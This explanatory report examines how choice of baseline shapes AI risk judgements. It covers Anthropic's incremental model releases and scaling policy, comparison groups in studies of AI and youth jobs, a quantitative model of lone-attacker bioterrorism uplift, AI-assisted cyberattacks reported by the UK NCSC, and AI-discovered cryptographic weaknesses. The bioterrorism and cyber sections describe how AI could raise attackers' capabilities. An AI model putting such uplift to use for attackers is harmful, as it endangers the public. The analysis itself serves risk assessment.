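Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large rise in risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose that regulators allow any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth over the best existing model. Ten releases in a row that each raised it by a tenth would all pass, and together they would multiply the attacker's chance by about 2.6. The comparison can also understate the risk when rival companies release similar models. If two of them release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to what the other's makes possible.

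Anthropic's documents from 2026 show how such a series might look. In June Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In September it said Mythos 5.1 had "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5. Later that month Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found that the model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz called its results a modest improvement all round and added, "The frog continues to boil." He agreed that the model was still below the threshold, but was not convinced that Anthropic's methods would detect a sudden jump in advance.

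Still, danger may not rise steadily with each new model. On the virology test, on which experts score about 22 per cent, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in April and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September, on a slightly updated version of the test. The test may no longer distinguish well between the best models, or their knowledge of virology may have levelled off while their other abilities grew. By contrast, the estimate of working days saved nearly doubled between September and November. An assessor who relied on either measure alone would be misled about the trend.

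One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed as new models are released. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much less capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses the same year in its threshold for novel weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This baseline will become harder to apply as fewer people work without newer AI, because testers will have to estimate how well people would have done without it.

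The policy also addresses marginal risk. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The current version, in force since July, allows the company to argue that a model adds relatively little to the danger "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

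Anthropic attached conditions to that argument. Its regular Risk Reports must state the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the company's own contribution is small. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk, so the company can use them to signal that the industry as a whole has become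 too dangerous.

These rules make it harder for total risk to grow unnoticed, but they do not stop it from growing. Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison with competitors played a major part. The argument also depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Other companies' models may be unavoidable for a single developer, but a government can set rules for every company, so it has less reason to treat those models' risks as fixed. Anthropic partly accepts this point, writing that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers.

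Statements of absolute risk at least let outsiders compare documents written months apart. In April Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with its safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". In September, for Mythos 5.1, it called the risk "low, but still not negligible". The difference may come from the terms on which each model was available, or only from the choice of words. If readers had been told only that each model was modestly better than the last, they would have had no reason to ask why the description of the risk changed.

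## Comparison groups in studies of AI and jobs

Economists who study AI and employment also need a baseline, but they can't randomly withhold AI from half a country's employers, as Hong and colleagues did with half of their volunteers. They usually compare occupations whose tasks AI could do with occupations it would barely affect, and treat the second group as a stand-in for a labour market without AI. Studies from the United States, France and Canada, published between August and November 2026, seem to support quite different levels of alarm, even though monthly employment data from payrolls and official statistics might be expected to leave less room for disagreement than there is over biological weapons.

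The most alarming figure is for the United States and comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. They accurately titled their summary of the results *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

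### A gap between two groups

Their data came from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three, which serve as the comparison group. The 19 per cent is the gap between the two groups, since 89 per cent of the starting level is 19 per cent below 110 per cent of it. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, and employment of all ages in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

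The gap between two groups can widen while total employment stays the same. In a hypothetical town, 100 young people work in offices and 100 in care homes. Three years later, 90 work in offices and 110 in care homes. An economist comparing the groups will find office employment 18 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with care work, although the town still employs 200 young people. If ten people moved from offices to care homes, each move widened the gap twice, by reducing office employment and by increasing care employment. If employment had instead fallen to 80 in both groups, the economist would find no gap, although the town would have lost 40 jobs.

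The gap is a relative effect, and the change in the town's total is an aggregate effect. A finance minister worried about tax revenue and unemployment benefits needs the aggregate effect, while a university advising students on careers may care more about the relative one.

### Measuring exposure

The size of a relative effect depends on which workers count as exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied mainly on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. These ratings describe what AI could do, so an occupation can score highly even if few of its employers use AI.

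The economists also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, which show whether people hand a task over to the model or work on it with the model's help. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and this pattern weakened steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on mechanism. It is also some of their best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown would not obviously hit those occupations hardest.

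Their comparison group has a weakness, though, because the less exposed workers are the same age but have much less education. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When the economists compared only the most and least exposed fifths, the gap was about 18 percentage points, and adjusting for education cut it to 9. If young graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists wanted to measure. They present the two figures as the ends of a range.

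### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called the AI explanation flawed and pointed to interest rates, which had begun to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap at 18 points, and the gap kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall. The reply is good but incomplete, because their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher interest rates affected office work.

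The start date also affects the result. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and it has since lost about 30. An economist who measured from that peak would report a much larger fall than one who started in November 2022. The pandemic gain had disappeared by then, so a simple return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years. However, generative AI can't explain the part of the decline that came before ChatGPT existed.

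A third explanation is remote work, which may make employers less willing to take on beginners. A study by Lambert and Schindler covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the study found that the apparent effect of AI largely disappears once remote work is taken into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked much the same question and got the opposite answer. They followed the same method as closely as the ADP payroll data allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They suspect the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings.

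The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national gap. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payrolls but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The results are close in professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Bureau weights its survey may account for some of that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending their figures to the whole economy. The evidence for a serious problem among young office workers is therefore much better than the evidence for a 19 per cent gap across all exposed jobs.

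### Fewer permanent contracts in France

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared occupations and firms in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. They found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. This comparison covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

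Both results can be true because departures were falling too. A firm that used to hire 20 people a year and lose 20 keeps the same headcount if it now hires 12 and loses 12. Eight fewer people a year find a permanent job there, though existing staff may notice nothing. Similarly, in the American payroll data, the gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, and departures have fallen in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

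Some news reports confused hiring with employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrote that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 of them a year. That wording describes a shortfall in hiring as a loss of existing jobs and presents AI as the proven cause.

Comparing firms has a weakness too, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide the jobs it has replaced. Remote work is a rival explanation in France too, and its effects are hard to separate from those of exposure to AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) linked a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs to the finding that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate.

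### A decline on both sides in Canada

In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. As in the version of the invented town where both groups shrink, young people are worse off, but comparing the groups gives no reason to single out AI.

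An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), used a finer measure of exposure that separated jobs AI might take over from exposed but "complementary" jobs, where AI is more likely to help the worker. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment generally grew in both groups. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, a commentary on that study, adds that businesses were hiring less whatever a job's exposure to AI, though coding jobs had fallen sharply.

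In Canada, the main alternative to AI as an explanation for rising youth unemployment is a weak economy. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, attribute more than 89 per cent of the recent rise to weak hiring. The weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Few teenagers hold the graduate office jobs at the centre of the American debate, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of their unemployment.

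A decline in both exposed and unexposed jobs does not fully rule out AI as a cause. If uncertainty about AI made employers cautious about all junior hiring, both groups would decline, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The Bank of Canada also found a difference between the groups when it looked at unemployment instead of the number of jobs. Since 2019, the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed occupations relative to others, mainly because people there have had more trouble finding work. That can happen even while employment grows, if the number of people looking for such jobs grows faster. But the Bank's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't account for all of the rise.

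The three countries' results are more consistent than the headlines suggest. In all three, young people are struggling to get hired, and none of the studies found that AI had caused a general fall in employment. The researchers disagree about whether young people have done worse in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, and how much of any difference AI has caused. They looked at different age groups and measured exposure differently, so some disagreement was to be expected.

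### Call centres

Call centres are a useful place to check for AI's effect on jobs because chatbots can do much of the work. In the United States, employment has fallen among the youngest customer service workers but stayed fairly stable or grown among older ones, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. A total for all ages would hide that difference.

A worldwide total can hide differences between countries in the same way. Suppose call-centre employment worldwide is 5 per cent below its peak three years ago, while one low-wage country has added thousands of call-centre jobs. This is more likely if companies are moving work to where wages are lower. The low-wage country's government could reasonably feel less urgency than the government of a country that is losing call centres, at least until chatbots become cheaper than local staff.

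The peak in this example is also a questionable baseline. If employment had been on course to keep growing by 2 per cent a year, the shortfall after three years would be about 10 per cent instead of 5. But some of that shortfall might have happened without AI, and the timing alone couldn't show how much.

### Acting now or waiting

In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's transformation of the economy, titled "We Must Act Now". Part of the case for urgency is that young workers may be an early warning, like the canaries miners used to detect gas, after which Brynjolfsson and colleagues named their study. The gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think such a persistent trend points to lasting changes in young people's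 prospects rather than a passing downturn, although they count remote work and pandemic schooling among the possible causes. Genre and Parpais offer some support, reporting that French firms in a survey of some 7,000 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

People who favour waiting stress how little anyone knows about causes. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has described research on AI and the labour market as "still in the first inning". The French Treasury's economists wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest. A wrong diagnosis could also lead to policies that don't help. If Lambert and Schindler are right about remote work, steering students away from occupations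 exposed to AI would do them little good, whereas getting new recruits into the office with experienced colleagues might help a great deal.

Both camps can accept that total employment has held up so far. They disagree about what the young workers' difficulties imply for the next few years, and disputes about jobs depend mainly on such forecasts. Some decisions don't require a forecast. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job loses the same experience whether the cause is AI, interest rates or remote work, so the case for helping now does not depend on the cause, though the case for taxing automation does.

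## Who is assumed to misuse AI: biological and cyber attacks

Economists can observe what employers have already done with AI, but people assessing deliberate misuse have to assume a hypothetical attacker, and nobody has yet carried out the most harmful attacks they consider. They must estimate the attacker's skill, resources and intent, and how many people or groups match that profile. The number matters because a little help for 20 million people can add more risk than a lot of help for a few thousand.

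AI can add to the danger from both beginners and experts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), summarising a discussion among specialists, distinguished "diffusion", in which more people acquire abilities that others already have, from "amplification", in which capable people become more capable. It added that the combination of the two makes it hard to govern AI with one set of rules for everyone.

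The most capable actors are not always the most willing. States can hire experts and build laboratories, but a disease they release may spread to their own population. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) judged that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term for reasons like this, although American officials had concerns about the capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. It was more worried about terrorists, lone attackers and apocalyptic groups, who had repeatedly tried to obtain such weapons. An assessor who starts from willingness rather than ability will therefore think mainly about people who have so far lacked the ability, rather than about states.

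### A model of the lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, quantifies the risk from one of these actors, a lone attacker who makes a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. A lone attacker here is one person, or a group of up to five, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. Because the model leaves out states and well-funded groups, he regards its results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk.

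The model multiplies six estimates:

1. the number of people with a given education who could afford the equipment;
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered;
3. the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a trial, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police;
4. the chance that such a person would seriously try in a given year, which Righetti takes to mean at least a month of effort;
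5. the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it did.

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth converts that chance into expected deaths.

Righetti makes the calculation separately for three groups. About 150,000 people worldwide have a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money. About 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 200 million have neither degree but could pay for the equipment.

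He has good data on education and on the severity of past epidemics, but much less on how many people could make a virus. Some of the experts he interviewed thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most beginners could succeed with online resources and courses. He settled on 20 per cent for the biologists and 1 per cent for the science graduates, drawing on earlier estimates and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters.

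Part of the difficulty is that most attackers would give up. Righetti estimates that about a third of those who work for a month would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. According to the survey, most of a science graduate's chance of success today comes from working for six months or longer. Helping only the most patient would add few attackers, so an AI system would have to speed beginners up a great deal to make many more of them dangerous.

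On these assumptions, about 89,000 people could make a virus today, and the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 0.02 to 1.4 per cent). Expected deaths are about 2,000 a year, which Righetti places well below other public health priorities.

He then supposes that AI passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, AI would have to help an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make an influenza virus within three months. It would also have to help graduates write attack plans that judges appointed by the US national security community rated 7 out of 9. In a 2023 RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no gain close to the first threshold, though it used mid-2025 models and a different virus.

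Righetti estimates that if AI passed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1 per cent a year (interval 0.15 to 13 per cent) and expected deaths to 14,000. In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify a virus that is more likely to spread. The number of capable attackers stays the same, but the epidemics become deadlier and expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year.

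### The same improvement in different hands

Righetti's published figures show how much of the increase depends on who is counted. His summary tables label one row as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but his detailed calculation treats the same figures as the share who get through. If the label were right, beginners would evade the police more easily than trained biologists do, and the number of capable people would be about 300,000 instead of his 89,000. The table below therefore treats the figures as success rates.

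| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
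| Release would cause an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the rows above them. For the biologists today, 20 per cent of 150,000 is 30,000, and about 20,000 of those would overcome the practical obstacles. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 170 years. A fifth of those attempts would cause an epidemic, which gives an annual chance of 0.12 per cent.

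An assessor who counts only trained biologists will conclude that AI doubles the risk, from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent. When the other two groups are included, AI raises the total risk from about 0.16 to 1.14 per cent, a sevenfold increase. One of Righetti's tables gives 33 per cent instead of 26 for the practical obstacles, which would make the increase nearly eightfold. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying rounded medians, but the totals are close to Righetti's 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, which he got from a simulation that draws repeatedly from the whole range of each estimate.

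The two assessors could agree on every number in the table. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today but only about a fifth once AI has passed the thresholds. Science graduates outnumber biologists by more than 130 to one, and Righetti assumes that AI would multiply the graduates' success in the laboratory by eleven but only double the biologists'.

Part of the sevenfold increase, however, comes from more people trying. Righetti assumes that twice as many non-specialists would try if they knew that AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the total risk would rise four- to fivefold. The assumption is reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve, but a laboratory trial could not test it.

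Peppin and colleagues had earlier cited estimates that only about 30,000 people have the skills and access to materials that a biological attack requires. That happens to match the number of trained biologists who could make a virus today, according to Righetti's figures in the table. But his figures also imply that another 400,000 or so people without such training could do it, because a very small share of a very large population is still a lot of people. A count of today's experts is therefore little help in estimating how many others AI might bring up to their level.

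### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and make their own estimates. He looked for experts with differing views, and they included Kathleen Vogel, who has asked in published work whether biological weapons are a "phantom menace". The reviewers' combined median for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, while his own estimate rose from 0.15 to 1 per cent. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

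The experts' own estimates changed less. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, and their median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a 40 per cent increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold one. Much of the difference seems to come from the number of capable people. The experts thought that number would grow from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti has it growing from 89,000 to 981,000, so the experts evidently expected AI to turn far fewer beginners into possible attackers.

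Righetti considers these results broadly similar to his own, and they are, relative to the width of the intervals. But the agreement supports the model less than it seems to, because the reviewers had read his reasoning and entered their estimates into his model before giving their final judgements. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. The reviewers' uncertainty also widened with each added assumption. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people and about a thousand for expected deaths.

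### Can anyone measure intent?

Intent is the most uncertain number in the model, and a critic could fairly object that nobody can measure it. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic of the kind Righetti describes. Public records also omit plots that the police kept quiet or the plotters abandoned. Those records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorists also copy one another, so a rate from a quiet decade may be a poor guide to the next decade.

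Righetti estimated the number of attempts a year per million science graduates indirectly, using several methods. Past attempts to obtain biological weapons suggested about 0.01, and publicly known plots to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1. Starting from the number of people with relevant extremist beliefs gave figures as low as 0.00002, while some answers to his survey were as high as 100, perhaps because people had misread the question. He settled on 0.03, or one science graduate in 33 million each year, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. He acknowledges that the choice between such different methods is largely a matter of judgement.

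One reply to the objection is that leaving out the number does not remove the assumption. Someone who calls the risk negligible because terrorists prefer bombs has also estimated intent, but readers can't examine that estimate. Righetti also suggests that government agencies with secret information may be able to narrow the range.

A further reply is that the comparison can hold despite a large error in Righetti's rates of intent. If all the rates are ten times too high, the risk with AI and the risk without it both fall to a tenth, and the increase is still sevenfold. This works only if the error is the same for every group. If he is right about the biologists but has overestimated everyone else's intent tenfold, AI would multiply the risk by less than three, on the figures in the table. If he has underestimated everyone else's intent tenfold, AI would multiply the risk by about 17.

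A minister also needs to know the size of the risk, since seven times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, and considers that enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If intent in every group were a tenth of what Righetti assumes, the figure would be about $10 billion, so the objection weakens the headline estimate more than it weakens the argument that beginners matter. That argument still depends on beginners not being much less inclined to attempt mass murder than Righetti assumes.

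### Attackers who are already active

Cyber attackers show their intent every day. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reported figures from Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He said that Britain's critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, electricity, water and finance, had faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026. He also said that hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran, had been behind three-quarters of the attacks on this infrastructure over the past year.

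States are much less reluctant to break into computers than to release a disease, because they can aim a cyber attack at one organisation, usually without risking uncontrollable spread at home. A ranking of threat actors that suits biological attacks may therefore be badly wrong for cyber attacks.

The NCSC also treats intent differently from Righetti. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. In Righetti's model, AI increases both the ability and the wish to attack. The difference makes sense if plenty of people already want to break into computers and have some idea how, while hardly anyone tries to cause an epidemic.

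Skill still matters in cyber attacks, but the number of attackers matters differently than it does in biology. In January 2024 the NCSC had judged that skilled and less skilled attackers, inside and outside governments, were all already using AI to some degree, and that its effect on the threat would be uneven. In Righetti's model of biological attacks, attempts increase when more people are able and willing to make one. A single cyber attacker can use AI to try thousands of organisations, so attempts can multiply even if nobody new takes up crime.

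### Familiar weaknesses

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyber attacks assisted by AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to Alexander Martin's article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using AI agents with software originally made for testing an organisation's own defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

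The same statement also contained much reassurance. Attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and the agency said that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Current AI-driven attacks are also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. The title of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), reflects both the reassurance and the alarm.

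How urgent the same evidence seems depends on what the defender has to protect. Suppose a region has 1,000 organisations, of which 100 have left a well-known weakness unrepaired. Attackers working by hand can examine 50 organisations a month and break into any that have the weakness, so they succeed about five times a month. With AI agents, they can examine all 1,000 and break into 100 in the first month. The other 900 organisations suffer no break-ins in either case. A well-run bank among them could see no reason to change its plans, while the minister responsible for the region would see a twentyfold increase in break-ins.

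Being preventable may even make a harm more urgent, because acting sooner then achieves more. But good practice is harder for some organisations than for others. A company with modern systems may be able to repair a known weakness in a day, whereas a hospital or water supplier may depend on old equipment that it can't easily update or replace. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the agency expected attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale. These warnings concern the same kind of familiar weakness as the November statement, but in places where repairing it may take years.

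The attacker's aim matters too. Martin also reported an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the AI attack tools. A criminal who wants money can move on to an easier victim, so an organisation with sound basic defences may escape because others have worse ones. A state that wants access to a particular power company has no such reason to move on. The same tool can therefore justify different levels of concern at an online shop and a power company, even if their defences are equally good.

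Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the activity comes from states. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of the threat up to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The agency can therefore see some attackers missing from public records, but its readers cannot check the classified part of its evidence.

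### What a strong model could find

Assessments of the most capable AI models start with what the model can do and often don't specify who the attacker would be. A British official, speaking soon after Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, cited tests in which the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. Human experts and automated tools had missed some of them for more than two decades. According to The Record, the British government's AI Security Institute gave "a more measured assessment", though it also judged the model more capable in offensive work.

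The official's account of thousands of unknown flaws is consistent with the NCSC's later finding that attackers were exploiting nothing new, because the official was describing what a strong model could find and the agency was describing what attackers had done with other tools. Anthropic had not generally released Mythos Preview, so an ordinary criminal could not sign up to use it. The people best placed to benefit at first were those the company gave access to.

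A newly found flaw also helps defenders if they learn of it first and repair it. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Horne said in early November that major technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, software that runs on much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand in its core in the previous month. Officials took these numbers as evidence that AI was transforming security, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The number of flaws a model finds is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself. An assessor would also need to know who has the model and how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems install repairs.

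Anyone who tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks also has to make assumptions about the defenders. A model that takes over an unmonitored practice network might still fail against a bank whose staff notice the intrusion within minutes. A test against alert professionals could understate the danger to a small local council with no security team. Two careful evaluations of the same model could reach different conclusions just because they assume different defenders, and neither would show how many attackers will get access to the model.

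The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was more urgent in tone than the agency's statement on familiar weaknesses about a week earlier. It said that progress in the most advanced models had changed the calculation of risk "for all organisations", presumably including those that already follow good practice. The November statement described incidents involving cheap and widely available AI, whereas the December one covered what the strongest models can do. An organisation that defends itself well against today's typical attacker may still have reason to hurry if that attacker will soon have a much better model.

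## The period covered and the time needed to prepare

A harm that is years away can be urgent if preparing for it takes longer. Secrets complicate this, because a thief can copy them in coded form today and read them whenever the code fails. In December 2026, these timing problems led to confusing news about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, messages and state secrets private.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", but they also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Cryptographers designed these newer standards to withstand quantum computers,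 which may one day break many of today's codes. The standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the newly found weaknesses.

Officials had given similarly mixed messages a few days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's NCSC confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use, but its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, stressed that there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

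### Mosca's inequality

Both messages can be right. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for organisations preparing for quantum computers, and it works for any advance in code-breaking. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to migrate to a new code, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old one. The organisation has a problem if

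*x* + *y* > *z*.

The organisation keeps sending data in the old code until it finishes migrating in year *y*, and the last of that data must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the code fails before then, anyone who kept a copy of the data can read it while it should still be secret. Security agencies call collecting encrypted data to read later "harvest now, decrypt later", and *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it was already a leading concern of theirs in September. The NSA believes that adversaries are already doing this.

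"There is no immediate threat" is a claim about *z* alone, namely that nobody can break the code yet, or at least not on any scale. Whether to start migrating now depends on *x* and *y* too. Take an online shop and a foreign ministry that use the same code, with invented numbers:

| | Online shop | Foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Years data must stay secret (*x*) | 3 | 25 |
| Years needed to migrate (*y*) | 2 | 8 |
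| Total (*x* + *y*) | 5 | 33 |
| If the code lasts 10 years | 5 years to spare | 23 years short |
| If the code lasts 4 years | 1 year short | 29 years short |

If the code lasts ten years, the shop can wait three years before starting and lose nothing. The ministry is already too late to protect everything, because messages an adversary copies today should stay secret for 25 years but will become readable in ten. The ministry will expose another eight years of messages before it finishes if it starts now, and eleven if it waits three years. In the last of those eleven years, the adversary will be able to read messages as the ministry sends them.

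Suppose AI researchers discover a weakness that cuts the code's remaining life from ten years to four. This changes the answer for the shop, which should now start at once, but the ministry should have started anyway. Whitehouse made a similar point when he said the discovery should end any suggestion that Britain's migration deadlines were optional.

Secrecy is the hardest case because a secret may have to last for years. A digital signature, which proves who sent a message or made a piece of software, often needs to resist forgery only until someone checks it, so *x* may be close to zero. American deadlines fit this difference. An executive order of June 2026 requires organisations to protect the exchange of secret keys in their most important systems by 2030, but gives them until 2031 for signatures. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish migrating. If migration takes until then, a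 secret that must last ten years is safe only if the old code remains unbroken until about 2045.

### Where the cryptography advice still conflicts

The NSA and Whitehouse were also addressing different people. The NSA was advising operators of classified and military networks, whose secrets may stay sensitive for decades and whose equipment can be slow to replace. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. People who use reputable services and automatic updates will get that protection without doing anything.

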